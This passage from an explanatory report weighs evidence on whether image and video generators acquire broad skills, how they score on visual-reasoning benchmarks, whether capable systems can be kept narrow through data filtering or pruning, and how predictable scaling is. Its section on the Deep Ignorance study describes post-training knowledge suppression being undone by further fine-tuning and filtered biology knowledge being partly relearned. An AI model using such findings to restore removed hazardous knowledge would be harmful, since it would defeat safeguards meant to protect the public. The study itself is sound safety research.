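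Google has described two of the routes in its own systems. Its 2022 generator Imagen passes each caption through T5-XXL, a large language model whose weights stayed fixed while the image network trained. Wiedemer and colleagues report, citing Google's documentation, that the paid Veo service they tested includes a prompt rewriter. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) that it trained that generator, which it offers to developers as GPT-image-1, on online images and text together. In *ViGoR-Bench*, a test of visual reasoning, Han, Huang and colleagues (2026) class GPT-image-1 and Google's Nano Banana Pro as unified models, their term for a single design that both interprets and generates pictures. None of these researchers works at Google, so their label is weaker evidence about Nano Banana Pro than Google's own description would be.

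### Imagen's text encoder

Google's paper on Imagen, *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), compared the effects of enlarging the text encoder, up to T5-XXL with 4.6 billion weights, and enlarging the image network. A larger encoder made the pictures more realistic and brought them closer to their captions. A larger image network also helped, but much less.

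They also replaced T5-XXL, which had learned from text alone, with the text encoder from CLIP, which had learned from pictures and captions. On a standard collection of captions, the two versions got similar automatic scores. On DrawBench, a set of test prompts, human raters preferred the pictures made with T5-XXL.

Imagen had to learn how things look from captioned photographs, because T5-XXL was trained only on text. T5-XXL may have learned that a Samoyed is a fluffy white dog, but the image network still had to learn what fluffy white fur looks like and how a dog's legs join its body. The comparison therefore doesn't show that most of Imagen's knowledge came from text. It measured realism and agreement with the caption, and a better reading of the caption directly improves that agreement. It did not measure skills such as judging distance or marking the edges of objects.

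For visual skills, Image GPT is better evidence because it was trained without captions. It shows that a network can learn from pictures alone to tell objects apart, even if it needs other data to learn their names.

The Imagen result implies that a developer can widen the range of requests a generator handles correctly by replacing its text encoder with a better one, without collecting any new pictures. A forecast based only on the size of the image network and its picture data would miss this improvement.

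### Veo and the prompt rewriter

Wiedemer and colleagues treated Veo and its rewriter as one system, so they could not credit the video generator with the sudoku solutions. To check how much the rewriter might contribute to the other results, they gave the starting pictures for some important tasks to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model that accepts images. Gemini could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry puzzles or a robot navigation task.

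This makes the rewriter an unlikely explanation for those successes, but "not reliably" doesn't rule it out, because Veo has ten tries at each maze. A rewriter that found the right path only one time in ten would have a 65% chance of finding it at least once in ten tries. The symmetry results are harder to explain this way, because Veo completed 68% of the random patterns on a single try with the best wording.

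A rewriter also has to put its solution into words. The missing digits of a 4×4 sudoku fit into a short sentence, but a route through a maze is much harder to describe in a way that a video generator can follow. *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such descriptions help, using prompts that spelled out the intended solution as explicitly as possible. Some video generators improved, especially commercial ones, but the gains were limited and the videos often still failed to show the complete solution. If Veo 3 behaves the same way, a rewriter that had solved a maze would often have failed to get Veo to draw the path.

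Gemini's difficulty was partly visual. It generally struggled when it got the maze as a picture, but when Wiedemer and colleagues typed the mazes out as text characters, it did better than Veo 3 on small mazes and worse on 9×9 ones. Veo therefore seems to have contributed the ability to see the walls and move a dot between them, which the language model lacked.

### Gemini's part in Vision Banana's scores

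The earlier table left out the two Vision Banana tests in which Gabeur and colleagues attached a separate Gemini model. One of them, SA-Co/Gold, contains 168,000 pairs of a picture and a phrase. In most pairs, the object named by the phrase is not in the picture, so the right response is to mark nothing. The researchers had not trained Vision Banana to do this, so they first used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to check whether the object was visible, and ran Vision Banana only when Gemini classified the object as visible.

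The combined score is roughly the product of two others. One measures how well a system decides whether the object is there, where 1 is perfect. The other measures how well it outlines the objects that are there, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| System | Deciding whether the object is there | Outlining it | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Banana with Gemini | 0.84 | 56.0 | 47.5 |
| OWLv2 | 0.57 | 42.0 | 24.6 |
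| DINO-X | 0.38 | 55.2 | 21.3 |
| SAM 3, trained on this dataset | 0.82 | 66.1 | 54.1 |

OWLv2 and DINO-X are specialist systems for finding objects. Vision Banana's combined score is more than twice DINO-X's, but the two outline objects about equally well. If DINO-X had made its yes-or-no decisions as well as Gemini did, its combined score would have been about 46. Nearly all of Vision Banana's lead over DINO-X therefore comes from Gemini's decisions, while its lead over OWLv2 comes from both the decisions and the outlines.

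The questions in the other test, ReasonSeg, refer to objects indirectly. If the question is what would keep the rain off, for example, the system has to mark the umbrella. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each question into a plain description, and Vision Banana then marked the object described. Together they scored 79.3 out of 100, while SAM 3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 77.0. Both systems had the same help with the reasoning, so the 2.3-point difference might reflect better vision.

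Vision Banana can interpret some descriptions without a separate language model. On RefCOCOg, it matched the combination of SAM 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Nano Banana Pro may itself have learned from text, so this result doesn't show that the skill came from pictures.

Judging which way surfaces face provides better evidence, because people rarely write down the angle of a cushion or a car bonnet. Gabeur and colleagues trained Vision Banana to colour each point of a scene by the direction its surface faces, using pinkish red for left, light green for up and light blue for towards the camera. Its average error across four datasets was 18.9 degrees, compared with 19.6 for the specialist system Lotus-2. It did better than Lotus-2 indoors and slightly worse on a set of outdoor scenes that Lotus-2 had trained on. A language model is an unlikely source for this skill, which must have come mostly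 from the pictures used in pretraining or the computer-generated examples used in the tuning.

### Three harder tests

The studies by Wiedemer, Gabeur and their colleagues come from Google and emphasise what its generators can do. Three benchmarks by researchers outside Google put more weight on failures. Guo and colleagues turned their study of Veo 3 into a test called MME-CoF. ViGoR-Bench covers both image and video generators, and VGI-Bench concentrates on video.

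| | MME-CoF | ViGoR-Bench | VGI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| First released | October 2025 | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Contents | 59 prompts in 12 categories | 20 kinds of task | 810 examples of 27 tasks |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with correct answers to compare | Gemini 3 Flash, with a checklist for each task |
| Best result | 1.72 out of 4 (Sora 2) | 46.4% solved (Nano Banana Pro) | 14.0% solved without any fault (Seedance 2.0) |

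The MME-CoF score is an average of five ratings, including how steady the video looks and whether it stays focused on the right objects. A video can therefore earn points without doing the task. Kling-v1, a generator from the Chinese company Kuaishou, had the highest rating for steadiness, 2.43, but a rating of 0.01 for following the instructions. The best rating for following instructions was only 0.59, from OpenAI's Sora 2. The categories average about five prompts each, so comparisons between categories depend on very few cases.

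Han and colleagues judged more directly whether the final picture or frame contained the right answer.

| System | Type | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | Image | 46.4% |
| Nano Banana | Image | 16.3% |
| GPT-image-1 | Image | 13.4% |
| Sora 2 Pro | Video | 10.1% |
| Veo 3 | Video | 8.4% |
| Kling 1.6 | Video | 1.6% |

Han and colleagues also tested whether a language model could make up for an image generator's weak reasoning. GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro broke each task into steps, and the image generator drew the steps one after another. GPT-image-1 improved from 13.4% to 19.7% and Nano Banana from 16.3% to 22.3%, but Nano Banana Pro fell from 46.4% to 40.2%. They point out that a system can plan correctly and still draw the plan wrongly, and that small errors in early drawings carry over into later ones. The experiment changed both the planning and the number of drawings, so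 it can't show how much the language model's planning helped by itself.

VGI-Bench, the most recent of the three, has the strictest scoring. He and colleagues gave each video a completion score of 0, 0.5 or 1 and checked it against a list of rules. A rule that the video broke x times scored 1/(x + 1), and the total was:

final score = completion × average score over all rules

A video that finishes a maze by driving through a wall loses points for breaking a rule, and a video in which nothing moves scores zero for completion. Seedance 2.0, from the Chinese company ByteDance, led on this measure with 51.0 out of 100, while Sora 2 scored 36.7 and Veo 3.1 scored 32.0. Under a stricter measure, which counts only videos that complete the task and break no rule, Seedance 2.0 succeeded 14.0% of the time, Veo 3.1 succeeded 5.3% of the time, and people succeeded 97.1% of the time.

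The difference between people and generators is real, but the test somewhat exaggerates it by holding them to different standards. The participants, all students with a computer science background, could draw on the picture or describe their solution aloud, and they passed if they had substantially achieved the goal, while the generators had to produce a faultless video. He and colleagues also kept a task only if at least one leading generator had solved a sample of it and at least one had failed, so the scores don't estimate how often generators succeed at visual tasks in general.

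The automatic judges also add uncertainty. The judge for ViGoR-Bench agreed with human experts on 78.6% of its ratings of final results. When people preferred one of two videos, the judge for VGI-Bench agreed with them 73.2% of the time. Differences of a few points between systems therefore mean little, but judging errors of this size can't account for most of the gap between 14% and human performance.

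### The kinds of reasoning that fail

Generators have the most trouble with tasks that take many steps under fixed rules. In ViGoR-Bench, success on mazes and jigsaws fell steeply as the grids got larger. In VGI-Bench, rule-governed puzzles were the hardest group overall, and the lowest scores came on tasks that depend on the order of events or on how things connect. Guo and colleagues found that Veo 3 could trace a short path with few branches but made wrong turns and sudden jumps on longer ones.

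Another common failure is losing track of objects. In one VGI-Bench video, a car is driving through a maze when a second car appears from nowhere. Guo and colleagues asked Veo 3 to handle a cucumber, and it produced a new one instead of using the one in the picture. The objects it had to count often moved or changed during the count.

Physical reasoning is uneven. Veo 3 drew reflections fairly reliably, but its gears did not mesh properly and its sliding objects broke basic laws of motion. In a VGI-Bench video, a laptop tilts up while the cup on its lid stays where it is. Veo 3 could rotate a flat shape by a small angle, but with larger rotations it often turned the shape in three dimensions. When it had to fold a solid in several steps, the result was misaligned. We would expect these failures from a network that has learned how common events look but not the exact rules behind them.

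Veo 3 was also weak on specialist knowledge. It couldn't find the structures that medical terms referred to, and it distorted scans even when it only had to zoom in. On charts it usually moved towards roughly the right area, but in tables it tended to pick entries at random.

The way diffusion models generate videos may be part of why they struggle with long puzzles. He and colleagues looked at unfinished videos from four open models, which typically took 40 steps to remove the noise, and recorded whether the visible solution changed between consecutive checkpoints.

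| Steps | Solution unchanged | Wrong solution became right | Wrong solution became a different wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | 70.1% | 0.9% | 6.8% |
| 4 to 10 | 69.2% | 0.0% | 23.1% |
| 10 to 20 | 75.2% | 0.0% | 24.8% |
| 20 to 40 | 90.6% | 0.0% | 9.4% |

Unlike reasoning language models, the video models almost never corrected a mistake. This fits the way diffusion settles the layout early. A user usually has to start again with new noise, which helps explain why ten tries improved Veo 3's maze results so much.

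These limits may not be permanent. Han and colleagues trained an open image editor, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, on 10,000 artificial 8×8 mazes. It solved 2% of the test mazes before training, 39% after learning from solved examples, and 97% after reinforcement learning. Nano Banana Pro, without this training, solved 11%. The test mazes were no larger than 7×7, so the editor had practised on harder mazes than it was tested on.

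Such training usually helps less on tasks whose structure differs from the training examples. He and colleagues compared the open video generator Wan2.2 with a version that other researchers had trained on a million artificial puzzles. On VGI-Bench tasks with a structure similar to those puzzles, the score rose from 15.3 to 55.8. On tasks with a different structure, it rose only from 29.2 to 35.4, and the older Wan2.1 got slightly worse on them after the same training. A forecaster should therefore expect a task that generators fail today to become solvable once a developer trains for it, but shouldn't assume that the improvement will carry over to unrelated tasks.

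### Drawing, matching the words and understanding

When DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion were the leading image generators, Gary Marcus's *Form, function, and the giant gulf between drawing a picture and understanding* asked three separate questions about such systems: whether they can make high-quality images, whether the images match the words, and whether the systems understand the world that the images show. Marcus answered yes to the first question. He thought the results on matching were mixed, because the systems could draw an astronaut riding a horse but had trouble with a horse riding an astronaut. He considered understanding the crucial question for progress towards general intelligence, and saw little sign that the systems had it.

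His answer on image quality has become safer since then. For still pictures, current systems are also much better at matching the prompt. Vision Banana, for example, can pick out one cat that is stretching and another that is cleaning itself. But video generators still often break explicit rules about what may move and how, even when the prompt describes the whole solution, so the answer for long instructions remains mixed.

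To test understanding, Marcus asked Stable Diffusion for pictures that depend on knowing the parts of objects and what they are for. He asked for a white bike with the parts that you push with your feet in orange, and for a person with the parts that hold things in purple. Ten tries at the second prompt produced one marginal success. These tasks have a clear right answer, so they are better tests than impossible scenes, where a strange picture might be a reasonable response.

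These results don't fully separate understanding from matching. Stable Diffusion could have learned what pedals look like and where they go, but failed because its text encoder did not connect "push with your feet" to pedals. The generator's failure to draw a white bicycle with green wheels also suggests a problem with matching, since that prompt names the part directly. Li and colleagues had also compared noise errors to recover knowledge from Stable Diffusion that its drawings did not show.

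Vision Banana passes some tests of this kind. It coloured a cat's ears orange and the background purple when asked to. In a picture where a toaster served as a game controller, it marked the toaster when prompted for the game control device. Gabeur and colleagues chose these examples themselves and had trained the model to colour in objects, so the examples show what it can do but not how often it succeeds.

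Marcus, however, meant more by understanding than recognising parts: a system must also be able to reason and act on its knowledge of the world. By that standard, current generators have some usable knowledge of objects, space and everyday motion, but they can't yet apply it reliably throughout a task with several steps. Vision Banana's measurements of distance in scenes it had never seen are evidence of that knowledge, while the 14% success rate on VGI-Bench and the cup that stays on a tilted laptop show its limits.

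### Skills outside vision

The evidence for broad visual skill is strong, and at least some of that skill comes from pictures. This evidence doesn't show whether a network can learn from pictures alone the skills outside vision, such as algebra, translation or chess. Gabeur and colleagues suggest that training on pictures could lead to "Artificial General Intelligence from Vision", but their tests cover only seeing and drawing.

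One example in ViGoR-Bench does involve a skill outside vision. The system gets a picture of two equations, 2x + 9y = 19 and 2x + 6y = 8, and has to draw the solution, which is x = −7 and y = 11/3. Han and colleagues report that only leading systems such as Nano Banana Pro and Sora 2 Pro showed they could answer symbolic tasks like this accurately. But if Nano Banana Pro is a unified model, as Han and colleagues believe, it could have learned its algebra from text. Veo 3 wrote nonsense when asked to solve equations on a blackboard, even though its rewriter could have helped it.

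A model could in principle learn such skills from photographs of whiteboards, worksheets and book pages, but the loss on pixels rewards them only weakly. Image GPT would have been a good system to test for them, but the evidence from it is about object recognition.

To test the claim directly, researchers could train an image generator on uncaptioned pictures, without a text encoder or any other language model, and then have it complete photographs of unfinished sums that were not in its training data. Accuracy well above chance would support the claim. Until someone reports such a result, the claim rests on the general argument about prediction.

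Jointly trained products can still have these skills. A forecaster who assumes such a product was trained only on pictures will underestimate it, because it may also have learned from much of the text on the web.

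## Whether a capable system can be kept narrow

According to Premise 5, a narrow task does not limit what a system trained on web-scale data can do. A developer who wants a narrow system could choose narrower data, or train on web-scale data and remove the unwanted skills afterwards. Choosing narrower data works for some tasks, because it has produced some of the most useful AI systems in science.

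### Strong systems with narrow data

DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. It learned from well over 100,000 experimentally determined protein structures, along with databases of related sequences. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) treat it as the model case of a specialist and credit its accuracy to training and network design aimed at a single scientific task. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human, Aguirre estimates that training AlphaFold took about one 100,000th as many arithmetic operations as training GPT-4.

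The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run a machine-learning model called AIFS alongside its physics-based forecasts since February 2025. AIFS takes the state of the atmosphere at two moments six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later. It then uses its own prediction as input to forecast further ahead. It was trained on decades of weather records.

AlphaFold and AIFS each had plentiful examples of their exact task. A protein's shape depends mainly on its amino acids and the forces between them, and tomorrow's weather depends on today's atmosphere, so novels and court judgments would not help to predict either one. Like AlphaZero, both systems are narrow because their data record one process or a few related ones, and better predictions never required them to learn about anything else.

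A text-to-image model also has plentiful training examples, but its customers can ask for a chess match, a heart operation or a street in Lagos, and knowledge of each subject improves the picture. A developer could train a generator only on wallpaper patterns, and it might draw excellent wallpaper, but the developer couldn't sell it as a system that draws whatever a caption describes.

### Skills that depend on other skills

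Some skills are hard to learn from narrow data even when the supply of examples is unlimited. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, demonstrated this with an artificial puzzle. It extends the odd-or-even puzzles from Michaud's earlier work on quanta, in which every puzzle was independent of the others. In the new version, a large puzzle combines several small ones:

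1. The network receives 64 random digits, each zero or one, and four switches.
2. Each switch goes with four fixed positions among the 64 digits. No two switches share a position, and the network has to discover the positions from examples.
3. When one switch is on, the correct answer is whether the digits at its four positions include an odd or an even number of ones.
4. When all four switches are on, the correct answer is whether the 16 positions together include an odd or an even number of ones.

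The researchers trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four small puzzles and the combined one, so only a fifth of the examples were of the combined puzzle. Within two billion examples, 27 of the networks learned the combined puzzle, typically needing fewer than 200 million. Another 40 networks trained on the combined puzzle alone, and none had learned it after two billion examples.

The combined puzzle is hard because a partial solution gives no advantage. A network that has found 15 of the 16 positions can still only guess, since the remaining digit is equally likely to be zero or one and changes the answer. Training relies on small adjustments that each lower the loss a little, but almost none do so here. Trying every possibility would also be impractical, since there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions from 64, compared with about 635,000 ways to choose four.

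The small puzzles let a network find each group of four positions separately. Once it can tell whether each group is odd or even, the combined puzzle only requires checking whether an odd number of the four groups are odd, which is another puzzle with four inputs. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the network computes the four small answers in its first hidden layer (a layer between input and output) and combines them in the second.

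Networks with only one hidden layer have no layer for that second stage. As the explanation predicts, they learned the combined puzzle less often, in 19 of 40 cases, and much more slowly. But they still did better than networks trained on the combined puzzle alone, so broad training must also help in some way that does not depend on a second stage.

The experiment gives one reason developers may end up with broad systems without wanting them. If a valuable skill depends on simpler ones, examples of the valuable skill may not be enough to teach it. However, only four particular puzzles helped here, and a developer who knew which ones mattered could have left out everything else. For most real tasks, nobody knows all the simpler skills required. Someone who wants a system to draft contracts, for example, can't say in advance which bits of arithmetic, grammar and commercial custom it will need.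 Web-scale data cover many of these prerequisites because they span so many subjects.

Michaud and colleagues call their puzzle "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks show such strong effects. They also point out that in many fields developers can train specialised models on data from that field alone. A self-driving car, for example, does not need to learn from a broad collection of text.

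Aguirre uses the same example to make nearly the opposite point. He agrees that fairly small systems can drive with reasonable reliability, but thinks that such a dangerous task requires a level of reliability that takes extensive knowledge of the world. Both can be right, because driving records contain plenty of ordinary traffic but may contain no mattress sliding off a lorry and few police officers directing cars by hand. Whether a task needs outside knowledge can therefore depend on how well the system has to do it. If a developer built an adequate system from narrow data, a forecaster can't assume that the developer will build an excellent one the same way.

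### Cutting a skill out of a trained network

A developer could also accept broad training and then cut the network down to the skills the product needs. This would be easy if each skill had its own neurons, the small computing units that make up a layer. Michaud and colleagues tested this on networks that had learned two separate families of puzzles, trying to keep the ability to solve one family and remove the ability to solve the other.

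They measured how much the loss on A changed when they switched off each neuron, then deleted the neurons that mattered least, which is called pruning. Accuracy on A fell quickly as they deleted neurons, but brief further training on A restored it. In many networks, B also survived. Even after they had deleted as many neurons as they could without losing A, a little training on B often restored some of that skill. The result varied a good deal between networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and in some of them pruning removed B permanently.

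Ordinary training doesn't push a network to keep its skills in separate places, so a single neuron often contributes to several. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks represent more features than they have neurons. If so, features have to overlap, and deleting a neuron slightly damages several of them instead of removing one completely.

The researchers got a cleaner separation by training the network further on A with a penalty on its weights:

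quantity to minimise = loss on A + λ × Σ √(sum of the squared weights of neuron g) over all neurons g

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. A neuron that is useful for A lowers the loss by more than its weights add to the penalty, so it survives, while the weights of the other neurons shrink towards zero. After this training, Michaud and colleagues could delete more neurons without harming A and could not recover B at any level of pruning.

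They also compared pruning with distillation, in which a small new network learns to copy the output probabilities of a large one. In one test, the large network recognised all ten handwritten digits, and the narrow task was to recognise the even ones with 97% accuracy. Pruning generally needed fewer examples to produce a small network than distillation or training from scratch. It was also the only approach that consistently reached 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

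For a more realistic test, the researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model from Meta with about a billion weights, and trained what was left on Python code. The pruned models needed much less data to predict Python as well as small models that were trained from scratch or distilled from a larger Llama. But after some further training, it made no difference whether the researchers had deleted the least important neurons or random ones, so their method did not find a distinct set of neurons for Python, if Llama has one.

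These results are better evidence about making models small than about making them narrow. Michaud and colleagues tested the pruned language models only on Python, so a model may have forgotten Roman history or may just have become worse at it. They acknowledge this gap and say that a more sophisticated pruning method might separate skills better. The comparison also leaves out Llama's original training. Making a narrow model by pruning requires a general model to start from, and that model still exists afterwards.

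### Leaving a subject out of the training data

For factual knowledge, leaving material out before training seems to work better than trying to suppress it later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the others on data without documents on subjects in biology that could contribute to weapons. They tested the models on related knowledge that is fairly harmless in itself.

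The filter removed 8.4% of the documents from the main phase of pretraining. A stricter version also removed 9.4% of the documents from a shorter final phase. The researchers had set the filter to remove too much rather than too little. Every model was trained on 550 billion tokens, so those trained on filtered data repeated some of the remaining text.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests of everyday physical reasoning, understanding of long passages and 53 subjects such as law and history. These tests excluded biology, virology and medical genomics. On the removed subject, the filtered models scored at the level of guessing on the harder of two tests. The researchers had designed both tests to rule out shortcuts such as always picking the longest answer, which gets 46% right on the standard multiple-choice version with four options per question.

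O'Brien and colleagues then checked how easily the missing knowledge would come back.

| What the filtered models received afterwards | Result |
|---|---|
| Further training on unrelated text | No improvement on the removed subject |
| Further training on about 300 million tokens about the subject | Substantial resistance throughout, for up to 10,000 training steps |
| A passage containing the answer | Good performance |

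The first row of the table shows the difference between absent and hidden knowledge. The researchers also treated the unfiltered model with a leading method for suppressing knowledge after pretraining. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the suppression, presumably because most of the knowledge was still in the weights. An evaluator who tested the filtered and suppressed models only at release would have found them similar.

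The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much training on the subject as models with the usual safeguards added later. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.06% of what the models saw in pretraining, and O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms. Relearning the subject therefore takes much more training after filtering, but it is still possible.

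The models performed well when given a passage, which shows that filtering had deprived them of facts but not of the ability to read a technical text and draw an answer from it. Combining filtering with the later suppression method reduced this ability, but every defence in the study failed when the models received both further training and the relevant text.

Filtering may also prevent only some kinds of learning. Other researchers have removed toxic text from pretraining data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but fails for general tendencies that a model can pick up from many sources. If the same holds for pictures, a developer could probably prevent a generator from learning the symbols in circuit diagrams. Perspective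 would be much harder to filter out, because almost every photograph contains it. Addition falls in between, since sums appear in many kinds of document.

A filter also has to find nearly all of the relevant material. GPT-2 learned a little French from text that OpenAI's language filter had missed, and Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that later reinforcement learning can build on very sparse material. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* was much more thorough for its subject, but the paper shows only that removing one subject is feasible, since the filtered models still knew about the 53 others. To make such a model narrow, developers would have to remove nearly everything else too, and the model would probably lose some of the simpler skills that its remaining task depends on.

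The study covered only one subject area and used text-only models that were weaker than others of their size. It can't show whether a much larger model could work out the missing facts from related ones. O'Brien and colleagues list the effect of scale as a question for future research.

### Whether specialised systems will win

Even where narrow training works, it may not be worth the money. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that broad systems may be the most efficient way to do even tasks that do not require them. He is mainly concerned with systems that make plans and know enough about the world to understand what gaining power would do for them, but the argument also applies to broad knowledge. Pretraining a large model is very expensive, but adapting it to another job costs much less, so a company that already has such a model has little reason to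 collect separate data and design a separate network for every product.

Current practice fits this argument. Michaud and colleagues observe that developers usually make a specialised model by training a general one further, and that the best systems for mathematics and programming also know about cooking and medicine. Their pruning experiment is also consistent with it, since a general model was the best starting point for a small Python model.

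Carlsmith also gives reasons to expect many specialised systems. Translating languages and classifying proteins do not seem to require planning, at least at the level systems had reached when he wrote. Specialisation has advantages in AI, as it does in factories, and developers worried about the dangers of broad systems that plan may prefer to build something else. AlphaFold's low training cost supports his caution, since it shows that a general model is not always cheaper.

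Goldfeder and colleagues, who include Yann LeCun, argue that specialised systems will outperform general ones. Their main reason is that every system has limited weights, data and computing power, so spreading them over more tasks leaves less for each. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning algorithm is best for every possible problem. They also cite negative transfer, in which learning one task makes a network worse at another because the two compete for the same weights. They doubt that an AI trained both to predict protein structures and to fold laundry would be the best at either.

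The theorem gives Goldfeder and colleagues less support than it seems to. It covers all conceivable problems, including ones with no pattern to learn, whereas the tasks people care about come from one world and have much in common. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that tasks with a shared structure can help one another, so such tasks don't simply divide the budget between them. In Michaud's experiment, the combined puzzle made up only a fifth of the mixture, and the networks learned it because of the other four-fifths. Protein folding and laundry are a good example for specialisation because they share very little, but understanding a caption and drawing what it describes share much more.

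The comparison between specialised and general systems also depends on what counts as specialised. The specialist trained on Cityscapes street scenes clearly beat Vision Banana, as Goldfeder and colleagues would predict, and the open image editor that Han and colleagues trained on mazes overtook the more capable Nano Banana Pro. But the editor had learned to handle pictures in general before it was trained on mazes. Its success is evidence for specialised training, but doesn't show that the editor would have done as well without broad training first.

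Goldfeder and colleagues recommend such a combination. They propose that the field aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. To make learning fast, they favour self-supervised learning, in which a network trains on the structure of unlabelled data, as next-word predictors do. They expect this to provide general knowledge that a system can then adapt to specific tasks.

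Their paper therefore defends specialised performance but offers little support for narrow knowledge. The kind of specialist they describe could know a great deal outside its specialty. It would also be harder to forecast than an ordinary narrow system, because a list of its current abilities would not include what it could learn by next week.

Aguirre defends specialised tools mainly on safety grounds. According to the Keep The Future Human website, his central reason is that systems combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy are highly risky, and nobody should build them until their security can be guaranteed. He instead proposes tools that lack at least one of these properties. The least worrying have only one. His examples are a bot that bids in auctions (autonomy), a small language model (generality) and the Go program AlphaGo (high intelligence).

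Aguirre's best argument is that people would give up surprisingly little by building tools instead of general systems. Physics and medicine already have human experts, so powerful tools could speed up their work without replacing them. If general systems turn out to offer something that tools can't, people can still build them later, once they know how to do it safely. Aguirre admits that waiting would delay some cures, but he considers that a small harm compared with an irreversible disaster.

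The proposal allows general systems that only answer questions, as well as groups of limited systems that people can monitor and that together achieve more than any one of them. However, Aguirre lists systems that generate speech or images among those that are "much narrower" than general AI. Many of them do use much less computing power, but their abilities can't safely be assumed to be much narrower. Nano Banana Pro can apparently solve equations, and many picture generators contain or call a language model. A regulator who approved picture generators as a class could let through systems with much broader abilities than the class name suggests. Aguirre warns that increasing one of the three properties a lot tends to increase the others.

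He also says that, to the extent that a tool acts on its own, its makers should be able to guarantee limits on what it does, with a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. Nothing in the filtering or pruning experiments comes close to this. O'Brien and colleagues note that attempts to extract knowledge from a model give only a lower bound on what a better attempt might extract. Aguirre hopes that mathematical proof can eventually provide stronger guarantees, and says that it already works for simple properties of short programs. But "knows nothing about chess" is not a simple property of a neural network, and it would need a precise definition before anyone could prove it.

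In a footnote, Aguirre describes how a developer with a fixed computing budget might use about half of it for general pretraining and the other half to train for very high skill in a narrower range of tasks. The result would be a superhuman specialist with near-human general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend something similar, and Carlsmith's efficiency argument implies that companies will build something like it. Such a system could have the same label as one trained like AlphaFold, and people could tell the two apart only by looking at how they were trained.

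## Predicting which skills a larger model will have

Developers can predict a planned language model's loss fairly well from a formula fitted to smaller models, but the loss doesn't tell them which skills the model will have. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks on which other researchers had tested models of increasing scale. In the best case, the score on a task follows a simple curve:

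score = a × exp(c × L) + b

L is the model's loss on text held back from training, and researchers fit the constants a, b and c to the results of small models. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) followed such a curve closely. On the rest, scores declined as models grew, rose and then fell, varied too much to extrapolate, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

The trend can also depend on which text researchers use to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On a conversational question-answering test, RedPajama seemed to be the better training data when they measured loss on C4, but C4 seemed better when they measured it on computer code. Small changes to a test matter too. On a set of common-sense questions, one research group's scores rose and fell as the loss improved, while another group found a clean trend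 with the same training text. The groups used different numbers of answer options, among other differences. The second group's models had at most a billion weights, so the comparison may not apply to much larger models.

Loss is a better guide to a model's skills when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that, with fixed pretraining data, models with the same loss have similar skills even if they differ in size or network design. A forecaster can therefore use one model's score to estimate the score of another model with the same loss. But a larger model is meant to reach a loss that no existing model has reached, so nobody has measured the scores at that loss.

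Rare skills can vanish in the average loss, and one way to prevent this is to look at the losses on individual tokens. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that uses these losses to forecast test scores. Across 66 tasks, the network outperformed the usual S-shaped curves by 44%.

### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Performance stays near the level of guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then rises sharply, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict the rise. The table shows where some of these abilities first appeared.

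| Ability | Model | Weights | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Add and subtract three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Benefit from writing out the steps of a maths word problem | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Answer exam questions on 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

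Wei and colleagues warn that these sizes are not fixed thresholds, since better data or training can make an ability appear in a smaller model. For example, GPT-3 needed 175 billion weights to add four- and five-digit numbers from a prompt. But when other researchers trained LaMDA models to write out their working, the method began to help with eight-digit addition at 40 million weights.

### How scoring can create a jump

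In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. As in LeCun's objection about long outputs, suppose that errors are independent and that one wrong step ruins the whole answer. If the model gets each of n steps right with probability p, then:

chance of a correct answer = pⁿ

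| Accuracy per step | 10-step answer correct | 50-step answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% |

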